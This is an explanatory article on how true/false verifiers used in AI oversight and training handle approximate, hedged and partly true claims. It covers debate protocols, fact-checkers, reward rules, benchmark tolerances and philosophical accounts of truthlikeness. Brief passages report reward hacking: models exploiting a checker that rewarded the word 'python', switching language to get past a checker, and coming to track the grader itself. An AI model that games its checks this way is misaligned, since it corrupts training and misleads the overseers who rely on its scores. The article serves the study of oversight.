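# Approximately true claims under true/false verification in AI oversight

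## True/false verification in AI oversight

AI oversight means checking what AI systems write and do. People do some of this checking, and programs and other AI models do a growing share. Much of it produces verdicts on answers, which developers use as test scores or as rewards in training. The person, program or model that gives a verdict is called a verifier, and the simplest kind returns only true or false, usually written as 1 or 0. This works well for arithmetic but less well for ordinary honest speech, because people round their numbers, say "probably" when they are unsure, and sometimes get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong.

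### Why overseers want a cheap verdict

AI systems now produce more than people can read. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes. When Anthropic looked back at bugs that had led to incidents on its claude.ai website, it found that this reviewer would have caught about one in three of them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

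Careful reading also takes a lot of time, even when experts are able to do it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so an expert has to check every passage, and reading a whole contract produces a training label for only one example. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, describe a model that works through hundreds of pages of company records and gives a yes-or-no answer for each law on whether the company broke it. Checking those answers by rereading the records would defeat the purpose of using the model.

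Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems accurately when the supervisor is slower or weaker than the system. Most proposed solutions try to reduce how much a person has to judge, and a yes/no question about one narrow point reduces it about as far as possible.

### Where the yes/no verdict appears

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI models to debate before a human judge. Both models see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. Each model is trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where that holds.

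Debate appeals to overseers because it leaves them little to judge at the end. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large software change. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of that library runs in production. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

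In their mathematical model of debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an efficient algorithm H: Q → {0, 1}, which takes a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. In a two-move debate about a question q, Alice chooses a statement x to make the output 1, and Bob then chooses a reply y to make it 0. Alice can force a win exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, that is, when some statement x makes H return 1 whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternating moves, but H still returns only one bit at the end.

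In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise modeled human judgment as an oracle, a function that one can query without seeing how it works, with answers of 0 or 1. They let the answers vary at random to reflect the fuzziness of real people, but each answer is still one bit. Guan and colleagues kept the yes/no oracle in 2026. Using this model doesn't require believing that human judgments really are binary, and Irving and colleagues call their own complexity arguments "analogies only". But the proofs apply to questions with a definite yes or no answer, and extending them to a claim like "about 30%" takes an extra step. Debate is also still a research proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI lab using such a protocol in production.

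Automated fact-checkers give the same verdict on smaller pieces of text. A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single label for the whole answer is not very informative. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits AI-written biographies into atomic claims, short sentences with one piece of information each, and labels each relevant claim as supported or not supported by Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of these claims that are supported. The 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 58.3%. Some other researchers had used a third label, "partial support", which Min and colleagues rejected because its definition may be subjective and annotators may disagree about it. Using only two labels required them to assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given claim. They chose biographies partly because these contain specific rather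 than vague statements. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source counterpart, restates the same assumption.

The verdict affects a model most directly during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives rewards for them, and changes accordingly. The rewards often come from a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers from many human comparisons. In each comparison, a person marks the better of two answers. Like a true/false verdict, this provides one bit, although the reward model's scores are on a continuous scale. Irving and colleagues planned to use reward models for debates as well, because having people judge every debate would take too much human time.

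The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes a newer alternative that replaces the human comparisons with checks that a program can run. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For school maths problems, the Tulu 3 checker extracts the final number from an answer and compares it with the reference. The developers set the reward at 10 for a match and 0 for anything else. The smallest Tulu 3 model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on a standard set of such problems. The developers also tried adding a reward model's score to the reward from the check, and found that this mostly added noise.

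Tests of finished models follow the same pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers as simply right or wrong, which they call a "false right-wrong dichotomy". Someone who knows only that a birthday falls in autumn does better on such a test by guessing "September 30" than by answering "Sometime in autumn".

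### How a reward changes a model

During training the model typically writes several answers to the same question. The verifier scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become likelier and low-scoring answers less likely. What counts is often the comparison within the group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the formula from GRPO, a widely used algorithm. Leaving out a tiny constant, it is

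A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the reward of one answer and A is the strength of the push towards it or, if negative, away from it. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the group contributes nothing.

Training also changes features of the answers that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that a training step changes the average level of a trait in a model's outputs by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplies each output's probability. Traits that tend to appear in rewarded answers therefore become more common. They first checked this in a toy setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A trait that played no part in the reward rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when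 it was negatively correlated. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, rewarding only correctness. The same formula closely tracked how much the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed.

Words such as "about" and "probably" are traits in this sense. If answers that contain them fail the check more often, training will tend to make these words rarer, even if no developer intended this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) raises the more worrying possibility that models trained this way come to track the grader itself, because doing so earns reward under almost any reward function.

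### When the verdict is wrong

Theorists sometimes assume a truth oracle, an idealised verifier that never errs. Real verifiers produce both false negatives, which are correct answers marked wrong, and false positives, which are wrong answers marked correct. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of competition maths problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model acting as judge produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Rules that match answers usually err by rejecting correct answers, and model judges usually err by accepting wrong ones.

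Random verifier errors weaken the training signal but don't reverse it unless the false positive and false negative rates add up to more than 1. The errors multiply the signal's strength by J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate). A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones leaves 70% of the signal.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In one experiment in the survey, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" left the model with 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% with a clean checker. False negatives do less obvious damage by slowing learning, and models find ways around them. One model switched to Chinese because the checker was rejecting answers in English. A large part of the case for strict checking is that wasting some good answers does less harm than training the model to fool the checker,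 which a lenient checker can end up doing.

Both error rates depend on a standard of correctness, and Gupta and Joshi point out that somebody has to choose it. The choice is harder for claims about the world than for arithmetic, where nobody disputes that 1/2 equals 0.5.

### One drug, four claims

Suppose that in a trial a drug lowered deaths from 10% of patients to 7.1%. The difference is 2.9 percentage points, which is 29% of the original 10%, so the relative cut is 29%. Asked what the drug did to deaths, an AI system might make any of these claims:

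| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| "The drug cut deaths by about 30%" | Approximate: the stated value is near the true one, and the wording promises no more than that |
| "The drug probably cut deaths" | Hedged: a word marks limited confidence |
| "The drug cut deaths by half" | Directionally correct: the trend is right and the size is wrong |
| "The drug raised deaths" | False, in direction as well as size |

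The kinds can overlap, since "about" is itself a hedge on precision.

A binary verifier that accepts only "29%" rejects "about 30%", "by half" and "raised deaths" alike. "Probably cut deaths" contains no number to compare, so the verifier needs another rule to judge it. It may count a missing number as wrong, or it may ignore "probably" and test whether the drug cut deaths, which it did.

Suppose a training group contains the four claims and a fifth answer, "29%". Under the stricter rule, "29%" earns a reward of 1 and the four claims earn 0, so the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The GRPO formula then gives "29%" an advantage of +2 and each of the other answers −0.5. Training therefore pushes the model away from "about 30%" exactly as hard as it does from "raised deaths".

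A graded verifier would separate these claims by returning a degree, meant to measure how close a claim is to the truth or how much of it is right. One crude version divides the error by the true value and subtracts the result from 1. "About 30%" is off by one point from the true value of 29%, so it scores 0.97, and "by half" is off by 21 points, so it scores 0.28. "Raised deaths" could score 0. Another designer might choose a formula that gives different scores. The FActScore of a whole biography is also a graded verdict, calculated by averaging binary ones.

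A calibrated verifier returns a probability that the claim is true. Under the standard test of calibration, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Dawid, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, about 70% of the claims to which a calibrated verifier gives 0.7 should turn out true. Calibration can therefore be checked only over many verdicts.

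A claim's closeness to the truth and its probability of being true are different quantities, even when both run from 0 to 1. A verifier that has read the trial report should give "the drug cut deaths by half" a probability near 0, because the claim is false, even though its closeness is 0.28 by the crude formula. A verifier that has seen only part of the evidence might give "the drug cut deaths" a probability of 0.7. That claim is true, and the 0.7 reflects the verifier's uncertainty. Training software accepts either number as a reward, so a developer who confuses them may not notice.

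An honest agent reports what it believes, with the precision and confidence it has. It might say "about 30%" because it remembers the result only roughly, or "probably" because it has seen only some of the data. It might also say "by half" in good faith and be mistaken. The strict verifier is clearly right to reject "raised deaths". Which of its other verdicts are mistakes, and what would an honest agent learn to say from them?

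## Approximate claims and the error a grader allows

The strict verifier's rejection of "about 30%" is the easiest of its drug-trial verdicts to dispute. The true cut is 29%, and a listener who hears "about" does not expect the exact figure. An approximate claim only has to be near the true value. It holds when |x − g| ≤ p, where x is the stated value, g is the true value and p is the largest error the wording allows. "About 30%" plausibly allows an error of two or three percentage points either way, so it holds when the true cut is 29%. "30.0%" would not hold, because it allows an error of only 0.05 of a point.

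The reference answer is usually also an approximation. If a trial report gives deaths in the treated group as 7.1%, the unrounded figure is between 7.05% and 7.15%. Even if the original 10% is exact, the relative reduction in deaths could be anything from 28.5% to 29.5%.

### Round numbers and loose speech

Linguists disagree about whether people who round their numbers are speaking truly. Peter Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, argues that they are not. If someone says that Mary arrived at three o'clock and she arrived a few seconds later, the sentence is false on his account, but close enough to the truth for the conversation. Besides its strict meaning, "three o'clock" has a "halo" of other times, ordered by closeness to three, whose difference from three the speakers can ignore in that context. Adding "exactly" shrinks the halo, while adding "roughly" expands the strict meaning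 to include the times in the halo.

His main evidence is that a speaker cannot admit the discrepancy. "Mary arrived at three, but she arrived shortly after three" sounds like a contradiction. If "at three" were true of any time near three, the sentence should sound consistent.

Manfred Krifka (2007) observes in *Approximate Interpretation of Number Words* that listeners use the roundness of a number to judge how precisely to take it. If someone says that Amsterdam is 1,000 km from Vienna, it would be odd to object that the distance is really 965 km, though the objection would be fair if they had said 972. Krifka explains that speakers prefer short number words when nobody needs the detail. Since few distances are exactly 1,000 km, a listener who hears that figure does better to assume that the speaker is counting in steps of 100 km or so. On that scale, 1,000 is the right value for a distance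 of 965 km.

Both accounts can treat "about 30%" as true when the real figure is 29%, because "about" makes the leeway part of the claim. They differ over the bare "30%". If "30%" is true on a coarse scale, a verifier that rejects it has produced a false negative. If it is strictly false but good enough, the verifier is right to reject it, and someone must still make the practical decision whether to reward answers that are good enough. Either way, someone has to decide how far from 29% an answer may be, so the dispute matters less to the designer of a grader than it might seem.

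The error in an approximate claim matters once people reason from claims that a verifier has passed. Rounding 7.1% to "7%" introduces an error of 1.4%. Someone who then calculates the drug's effect from 10% and 7% gets a cut of 30% instead of 29%, an error of 3.4%. Each step was good enough in its own context, but the result is less accurate than the rounded figure. Strictly true premises don't carry this risk, which is one reason to record true claims separately from those that are only close enough.

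Approximation is easy to confuse with vagueness. "The drug cut deaths substantially" is vague because two people who know every number in the trial could still disagree about it, and "exactly substantially" makes no sense. "30%" has a strict meaning, which a speaker can restore by adding "exactly". "About 30%" is partly vague, since it names a precise number but leaves open whether 26% would count. A numerical tolerance removes that vagueness by stipulating which numbers count.

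A difference of notation, such as "0.5" for "1/2", involves no error, so a checker that rejects it needs a better parser rather than a larger error tolerance. Notation differences are harder to tell from approximations in a list of rejected answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) catalogues correct answers that a maths checker marked wrong. In two of its examples, the reference was a fraction and the model answered with a decimal. The answer 6.015625 is exactly equal to the reference, 6 1/64, while 85.71 is a rounded value of 600/7.

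### Absolute, relative and per-question tolerance

A verifier's tolerance is the error it allows before marking an answer false, and it may not match the precision that the claim's wording implies. If the tolerance is too narrow for the claim, the verifier can reject "about 30%" when it is true. If the tolerance is too wide, the verifier can accept "exactly 30%" when it is false.

With an absolute tolerance a, a grader accepts an answer x if |x − g| ≤ a, where g is the reference value. If a is one percentage point, "30%" passes against a reference of 29%. With a relative tolerance b, the grader accepts x if |x − g| ≤ b|g|. The relative error in this example is 1/29, or about 3.4%, so "30%" passes at a tolerance of 5% and fails at 1%. A designer can also set lower and upper limits for each question.

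A single absolute tolerance does not suit every question. An allowance of 1 is extremely strict for the population of a city and useless for a proportion, which must lie between 0 and 1. Relative tolerances adjust to the size of the number, but then the verdict depends on which number the question asks for. In the drug trial, 7.1% of treated patients died and 92.9% survived. Rounding to "7% died" gives a relative error of 1.4%, while rounding to "93% survived" gives one of 0.1%. A grader with a 1% relative tolerance rejects the statement about deaths and accepts the statement about survival, though both give the same information with the same rounding.

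Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found a related fault in working software. One of the four maths checkers in the audit treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01% of the reference answer. Xin tested it with answers that were wrong by exactly one. The checker rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. It would therefore accept 10,001 in place of 10,000, which is wrong if the question asks for a count. The checker wrongly accepted 16.0% of all 1,287 test answers, but this average doesn't show the jump at 10,000. The other three checkers had no such tolerance and made none of these mistakes, which is a fair reason to require an exact match wherever the answer is a whole number that can be worked out.

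Writing a range for each question avoids both problems but takes more work, and it leaves the edge problem, which affects every yes/no grader of quantities. In *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a test of the calculations that hospital physicists make for radiation treatment and imaging, the cutoff worked as designed. The grader accepted all 9,000 answers whose error was 0.9 times the allowed amount and rejected all 9,000 whose error was 1.1 times that amount. With a tolerance of 1% and a true value of 100, such a grader gives 100.0 and 100.9 the same reward but fails 101.1, which is only 0.2 above 100.9.

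Moving the error limit does not stop a true/false verifier from giving opposite verdicts to nearly identical answers. If the answers run from 100 to 200 in steps of 0.001, and the verifier accepts the answer at one end and rejects the answer at the other, its verdict must change somewhere between two answers that differ by only 0.001. Only a verifier that can return values between 0 and 1 can make that change gradual.

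### How one factual test rewrote its answers

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reworks a test of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Models answer from memory, and another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's grading instructions required a number to match the reference "to the last significant figure". Haas and colleagues had this grader grade each answer ten times, then read the answers whose grades varied most to find out where it was unreliable.

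Approximate numbers were one recurring cause. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, and the reference answer was 200. A model replied that she could classify three a minute, which makes 180 an hour. Both "200 an hour" and "three a minute" are round figures and could easily describe the same speed. Multiplying three by 60 produced a number that looks more precise than the original estimate.

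Haas and colleagues replaced the significant-figure rule with a stated range for each numerical question. They sorted the answers as follows.

| Kind of answer | Error allowed | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 89 (44%) |
| Measurements and counts from about 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 (42%) |
| Measurements and totals above about 10,000 | About 5% | 12 (6%) |
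| Codes, identifiers and faulty entries | Outside the scheme | 16 (8%) |

Several grades changed from incorrect to correct. A model answered that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference is 8,282, and the new range runs from 8,199 to 8,365. Another answer gave the length of a 1989 cycle race as 103 km, the lowest value the new range accepts for a reference of 105 km. In a third case, a model was off by one day on a chief justice's term of 1 year and 161 days.

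The ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the 1,073 questions that remained at that stage. The difference is roughly 20 questions, about a fifth of the 96 for which the scheme allows any leeway.

One of the changed grades is harder to defend. The model was asked for "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 and replied that the exact number was 2,111,532, which is 46 short of the reference. This answer is now graded correct because the allowed range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. On Lasersohn's account, the word "exact" removes the halo, so the claim is false. On Krifka's account, an unrounded seven-digit figure also implies full precision. The range depends only on the size of the number, so a falsely precise figure gets the same credit as "2.1 million".

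A better reason for the range is that reputable sources can give slightly different figures. Haas and colleagues compared their sources and dropped numerical questions where any source's answer was more than 5% from the reference. The sources for the remaining questions can still differ by less than that, and a strict grader would then mark a model wrong for having learned its figure from a different reputable source.

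Under this scheme, the margin jumps from about 100 for a reference of 9,999 to about 500 for a reference of 10,001. For whole-number counts between 51 and 99, a 1% margin is less than one, so it allows no error. Haas and colleagues describe the boundaries as general guides and chose the range for each question individually, so they could adjust such cases by hand. The race distance, for instance, has a margin of nearly 2%.

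The grader's instructions also cover the word "around". When the reference is 120,000 and the acceptable range is 118,000 to 122,000, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. The final score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. An answer that counts as not attempted lowers only the first share, so adding "around" to a wrong number reduces the penalty. This is generous, since few people would accept "around 100,000" for 120,000. The numerical examples in the instructions do not include "around 120k". If the grading model applied the same reasoning to it, an honest agent would lose credit for a correct answer by including "around".

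### A tolerance derived from rounding

Haas and colleagues set their margins by judgment, but Nusrat tried to derive margins for MedPhysBench. They had to come from the problems themselves, because none of the protocols behind the problems sets a tolerance for grading a hand calculation against an exact answer. Nusrat aimed to allow about as much error as legitimate rounding can cause.

For each type of problem and level of difficulty, Nusrat took 300 problems and changed every decimal input at random by up to 0.05%. Nusrat made 20 such changes to each problem and measured its sensitivity by the largest shift in its answer. Nusrat then added the rounding of the final answer to the 99th percentile of these shifts, and set the tolerance to the smallest of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% that covered the total. Most problem types got a tolerance of 1%, and the tolerances range from 0.5% to 2%. Nusrat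 widened one derived tolerance from 1% to 2% because solvers of the hardest problems also have to calculate and round intermediate distances.

Nusrat then measured how often the tolerance lets wrong answers pass. The test comes with a list of 97 mistakes that a physicist could make, such as leaving out a correction factor. Some mistakes can occur at more than one level of difficulty, which makes 180 cases, and Nusrat computed the wrong answer for each case on 500 sets of inputs. In 146 cases the mistake typically shifted the answer by at least twice the tolerance, and the grader rejected between 71% and 100% of the wrong answers in each case. In 26 cases the typical shift was smaller than the tolerance, and the grader rejected no more than 48% of the wrong answers in any of them.

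Some of the mistakes that a grader misses are breaches of protocol. In the hardest version of the problem about calibrating a treatment beam, a solver can leave out the correction for the polarity of the measuring chamber, or the one for the electrometer, and still be marked correct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made two errors in its calibration answers that offset each other enough to keep the result within the tolerance. According to Nusrat, such a grader can confirm only that the number is within the tolerance, not that the model followed the protocol.

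A small percentage tolerance does not guarantee a demanding test either, because strictness also depends on how widely the correct answers are spread. The calibration problems have the tightest tolerance, 0.5%, but the correct answers to the hardest of them vary so little that submitting the same number every time passes 29%.

MedPhysBench also rejects any answer that gives a range. A model that writes "99 to 101" fails even if the grader would have accepted every number in that range. An honest agent that wants the reward therefore has to give one number and leave out how precisely it knows the value.

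### How much the width matters

A grader for environmental science allows considerably more error. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere. Models answer by writing a program, and the grader accepts the program's output if it is within 5% of the reference answer.

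In MedPhysBench, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the same correction in 19 of 20 problems about how long to run a treatment beam. The omission raises the result by 3.0% to 6.5%, depending on the beam's energy. A 1% tolerance catches all of these errors, but a 5% tolerance would let the smaller ones through. Whether 5% is too wide therefore depends on the mistakes that people or models tend to make in a given field.

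For many calculations, though, widening the tolerance changes very little. Ran and colleagues graded the same answers to an older set of 670 atmospheric problems at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. Raising the tolerance from 5% to 20% increased six models' scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 points, and the best model went from 60.0% to 61.9%. Most of the failed answers were far from the reference answer. Removing problems with faulty reference answers raised scores more, by 6 to 18 points. The models could use computers for arithmetic, so they had little need to round. Near misses are probably more common when a model recalls figures from memory, as it does in SimpleQA Verified.

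Multiple-choice questions are far more lenient than any of these tolerances. When Ran and colleagues gave models the same problems with four options, accuracy was 20 to 39 points higher than under the 20% tolerance, even after a correction for lucky guesses. When a model's calculated value was far off, it often calculated the same wrong value in the multiple-choice version and then chose the nearest option. A model that does this is marked correct whenever the right option is the closest one, however large its error.

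### How often checkers reject correct answers

The graders above have stated tolerances. Most checkers used in training match answers by hand-written rules, and precision and recall measure how well they do it. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, so a recall of 0.9 means a false negative rate of 10%.

Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers reach an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 in general science, with very few wrong acceptances. The figures come from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who tested three widely used checkers on the answers of one strong open model in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The mathematics figures are averages over four sets of problems.

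| Checker | Recall, mathematics | Recall, general science | Precision, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Hugging Face | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

In mathematics, all three checkers had precision above 0.99, so an answer that passes is almost certainly right. However, the checkers can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, and in general science two of the three rejected more than half of them. Huang and colleagues also found that recall in mathematics declined as the answering models got stronger, because only those models can solve the harder problems, whose answers the rules handle badly.

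The rejected answers that Huang and colleagues print as examples differ from the reference answers in notation. In one, the reference angle is π/4 and the model answers 45°. In another, the reference uses a symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the model writes out the formula. Huang and colleagues attribute the poor results in science to more varied and less structured answers. Physics and finance also involve more rounding than competition mathematics, so approximation may account for part of the drop, but the recall figures do not separate its effect from that of answer format. To decide which answers were really correct, Huang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each one expressed "the same meaning or information" as the reference. The instruction states no tolerance, so GPT-4o had to judge whether a rounded number qualified.

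Xin audited four checkers by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning and counting how many of the rewrites each checker accepted. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one checker, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and a full stop after a fraction was enough to get a correct answer marked wrong. All these rejections were due to format rather than approximation, because every rewrite had exactly the same value as the reference.

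Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit by Xu and colleagues in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Xu and colleagues had a model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, and kept the answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models then rechecked these answers, and both judged 87,000 of them correct. The team read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one.

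The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, although the abstract of *TinyV* describes it as a share of all the model's answers. It also differs from the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected. Suppose a checker receives 1,000 correct answers and 160 wrong ones, and rejects 100 of the correct ones and all of the wrong ones. Of its 260 rejections, 38.5% are mistakes, but its false negative rate is only 10%. When most of the answers are correct, a large share of rejections can be mistakes even if the checker has good recall.

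Xu and colleagues sorted the mistaken rejections into seven classes. The most common involved ordinary language in the answer, such as "odd" where the reference reads "any odd number of participants", followed by formatting and then notation. Approximate answers fall into a less common class, differences in how a number is written, which also includes exact equivalents such as 10³ and 1000. Most of the correct answers that the checker rejected were therefore not approximate claims. The 38.5% mainly shows that the checker's rules for matching text were weak, and it is poor evidence that binary checking penalizes honest rounding.

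The two kinds of error also need different remedies. Better parsing can recover the answer that ended in a full stop without accepting anything false, but it cannot settle whether to accept 1.3% when the reference is 1.27%, another of Xu and colleagues' examples. That answer is off by 2.4%, so the 5% rule for atmospheric problems would accept it and the 1% rule for most radiation problems would not. Xu and colleagues count it as correct. They then trained a small model to re-examine answers that the rules reject, using training examples that included numerical approximations generated and approved by larger models. The small model therefore learned a tolerance of its own from examples, and because nobody has written it down, an agent that rounds honestly cannot look it up.

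## Partly true and directionally correct claims

The claim "the drug cut deaths by half" is false under any sensible tolerance if the true cut is 29%. A graded verifier still gives it more credit than "the drug raised deaths". Grading this way assumes that one false claim can be closer to the truth than another, and in simple cases almost everyone agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the claim that the solar system has nine planets. This is false, since there are eight, but it is much closer to the truth than nine billion.

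*The Relativity of Wrong* (Asimov, 1989) applies the same idea to science, replying to a student who had written to Asimov that scientists in every century turn out to be wrong. A flat earth would curve by 0 inches per mile, and a perfect sphere of the earth's size would curve by about 8. The real earth bulges slightly at the equator, so its curvature varies between 7.973 and 8.027 inches per mile. The flat and spherical theories are both false, but the spherical one is far less wrong.

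Philosophers call this kind of closeness truthlikeness, or verisimilitude. Karl Popper needed the idea because he thought most scientific theories are false, including the successful ones, but still wanted to say that science makes progress. Johansson (2016), in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, quotes him as wanting to say that Einstein's theory of gravity may not be true but is a better approximation than Newton's. Individual judgments like this are easy to make, but a verifier needs a general rule for making them, which proved much harder to find.

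### Popper's definition and why it fails

In the early 1960s Popper proposed judging which of two claims is closer to the truth by comparing everything that follows logically from each. "There are nine planets" has true consequences, such as "there are more than five planets", and false ones, such as "there is an odd number of planets". By his definition, claim A is closer to the truth than claim B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false consequences that B lacks, and does better than B on at least one of these counts.

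The definition gives sensible results for true claims. It ranks "there are between seven and nine planets" above "there are zero or more planets" because the first implies more truths. But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that the definition never ranks one false claim above another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) sets out the proof in two halves. Suppose A is "the drug cut deaths by half" and B is "the drug raised deaths", and both are false.

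Suppose first that A has a true consequence, a, that B lacks. Here a could be "the drug cut deaths".

1. Because A is false, it has at least one false consequence, f. Here f could be "the drug cut deaths by half".
2. A implies both a and f, so it implies the combined statement "a and f", which is false because f is false.
3. B does not imply "a and f", because it would then imply a.
4. A therefore has a false consequence that B lacks, so A is not closer to the truth.

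Now suppose that B has a false consequence, g, that A lacks, such as "the drug raised deaths".

1. Take the statement "if f, then g". In standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so this one is true.
2. B implies g, so it also implies "if f, then g".
3. A does not imply "if f, then g". A already implies f, and the two together would give g.
4. B therefore has a true consequence that A lacks, so again A is not closer.

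To be closer to the truth, A would have to improve on one of the two counts, but improving on either makes it worse on the other. In the second half of this argument, "the drug raised deaths" gets credit for implying "if the drug cut deaths by half, it raised deaths". Nobody would want to reward that implication, but Popper's definition counts every consequence equally.

Comparing only the true consequences of claims does not measure their closeness to the truth, because adding any statement to a false claim would then bring it closer. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper eventually said that a precise definition was unnecessary. That may be enough for a philosopher of science, but a program that awards partial credit has to calculate how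 close a claim is to the truth.

Other philosophers kept Popper's approach but counted only relevant consequences. One version counts basic statements, such as "it is hot", and their negations. This rules out artificial combinations like "a and f". It also resembles how some automated fact-checkers split text into atomic claims. However, it gives no credit to "it is hot or rainy", because no basic statement follows from that.

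### Counting errors feature by feature

In the 1970s, Tichý and Risto Hilpinen instead compared the situation a claim describes with the actual one, an approach that Ilkka Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie developed further. In Tichý's example, the weather is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. If it is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" has one error, "cold, dry and windy" has two, and "cold, dry and still" has three. Popper's definition cannot rank these three claims.

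One way to score a claim that leaves a feature open is to average the number of errors across the states it covers. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. "Hot and rainy" covers one state with no errors and another with one error, so its distance from the truth is 0.5. "Hot, rainy and still" is false and has a distance of 1. "It is hot or it isn't" is true but covers all eight possible states, so its distance is 1.5. A precise claim with one mistake can therefore be closer to the truth than an uninformative true claim.

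Averaging is one of several possible formulas, and they can rank the same claims differently. "Cold, dry and still" adds a third error to "cold and dry". The average rises from 2.5 to 3, so the extra error makes the claim worse. Niiniluoto proposed a measure that also rewards being specific. It averages the error count of the claim's best state and the sum of the errors over all its states. "Cold and dry" then gets (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, and "cold, dry and still" gets (3 + 3)/2 = 3, so the extra error makes the claim better. The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner consider this conflict the main defect of the approach, since there seems to be no objective way to choose between the formulas.

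### Miller's objection

Miller had a more serious objection, which applies even to claims that leave nothing open. He defined two new weather words. The weather is "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new words, together with "hot", can describe all eight states.

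The true state is hot, minnesotan and arizonan. The claim "cold, rainy and windy" had one error, but it is now wrong on all three features, because cold, rainy weather isn't minnesotan and cold, windy weather isn't arizonan.

| Claim | Errors in the original words | In Miller's words | Errors in Miller's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
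| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The best of the three claims has become the worst. Neither vocabulary is logically more basic than the other. Miller's words can be defined as complicated combinations of the ordinary ones, but someone who grew up with his words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan".

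One reply is that some words correspond to real divisions in nature, as "rain" does to a physical process, while "minnesotan" is an artificial grouping. On this view, science can tell us which features to count, but we need to know them before we can estimate how close any claim is to the truth.

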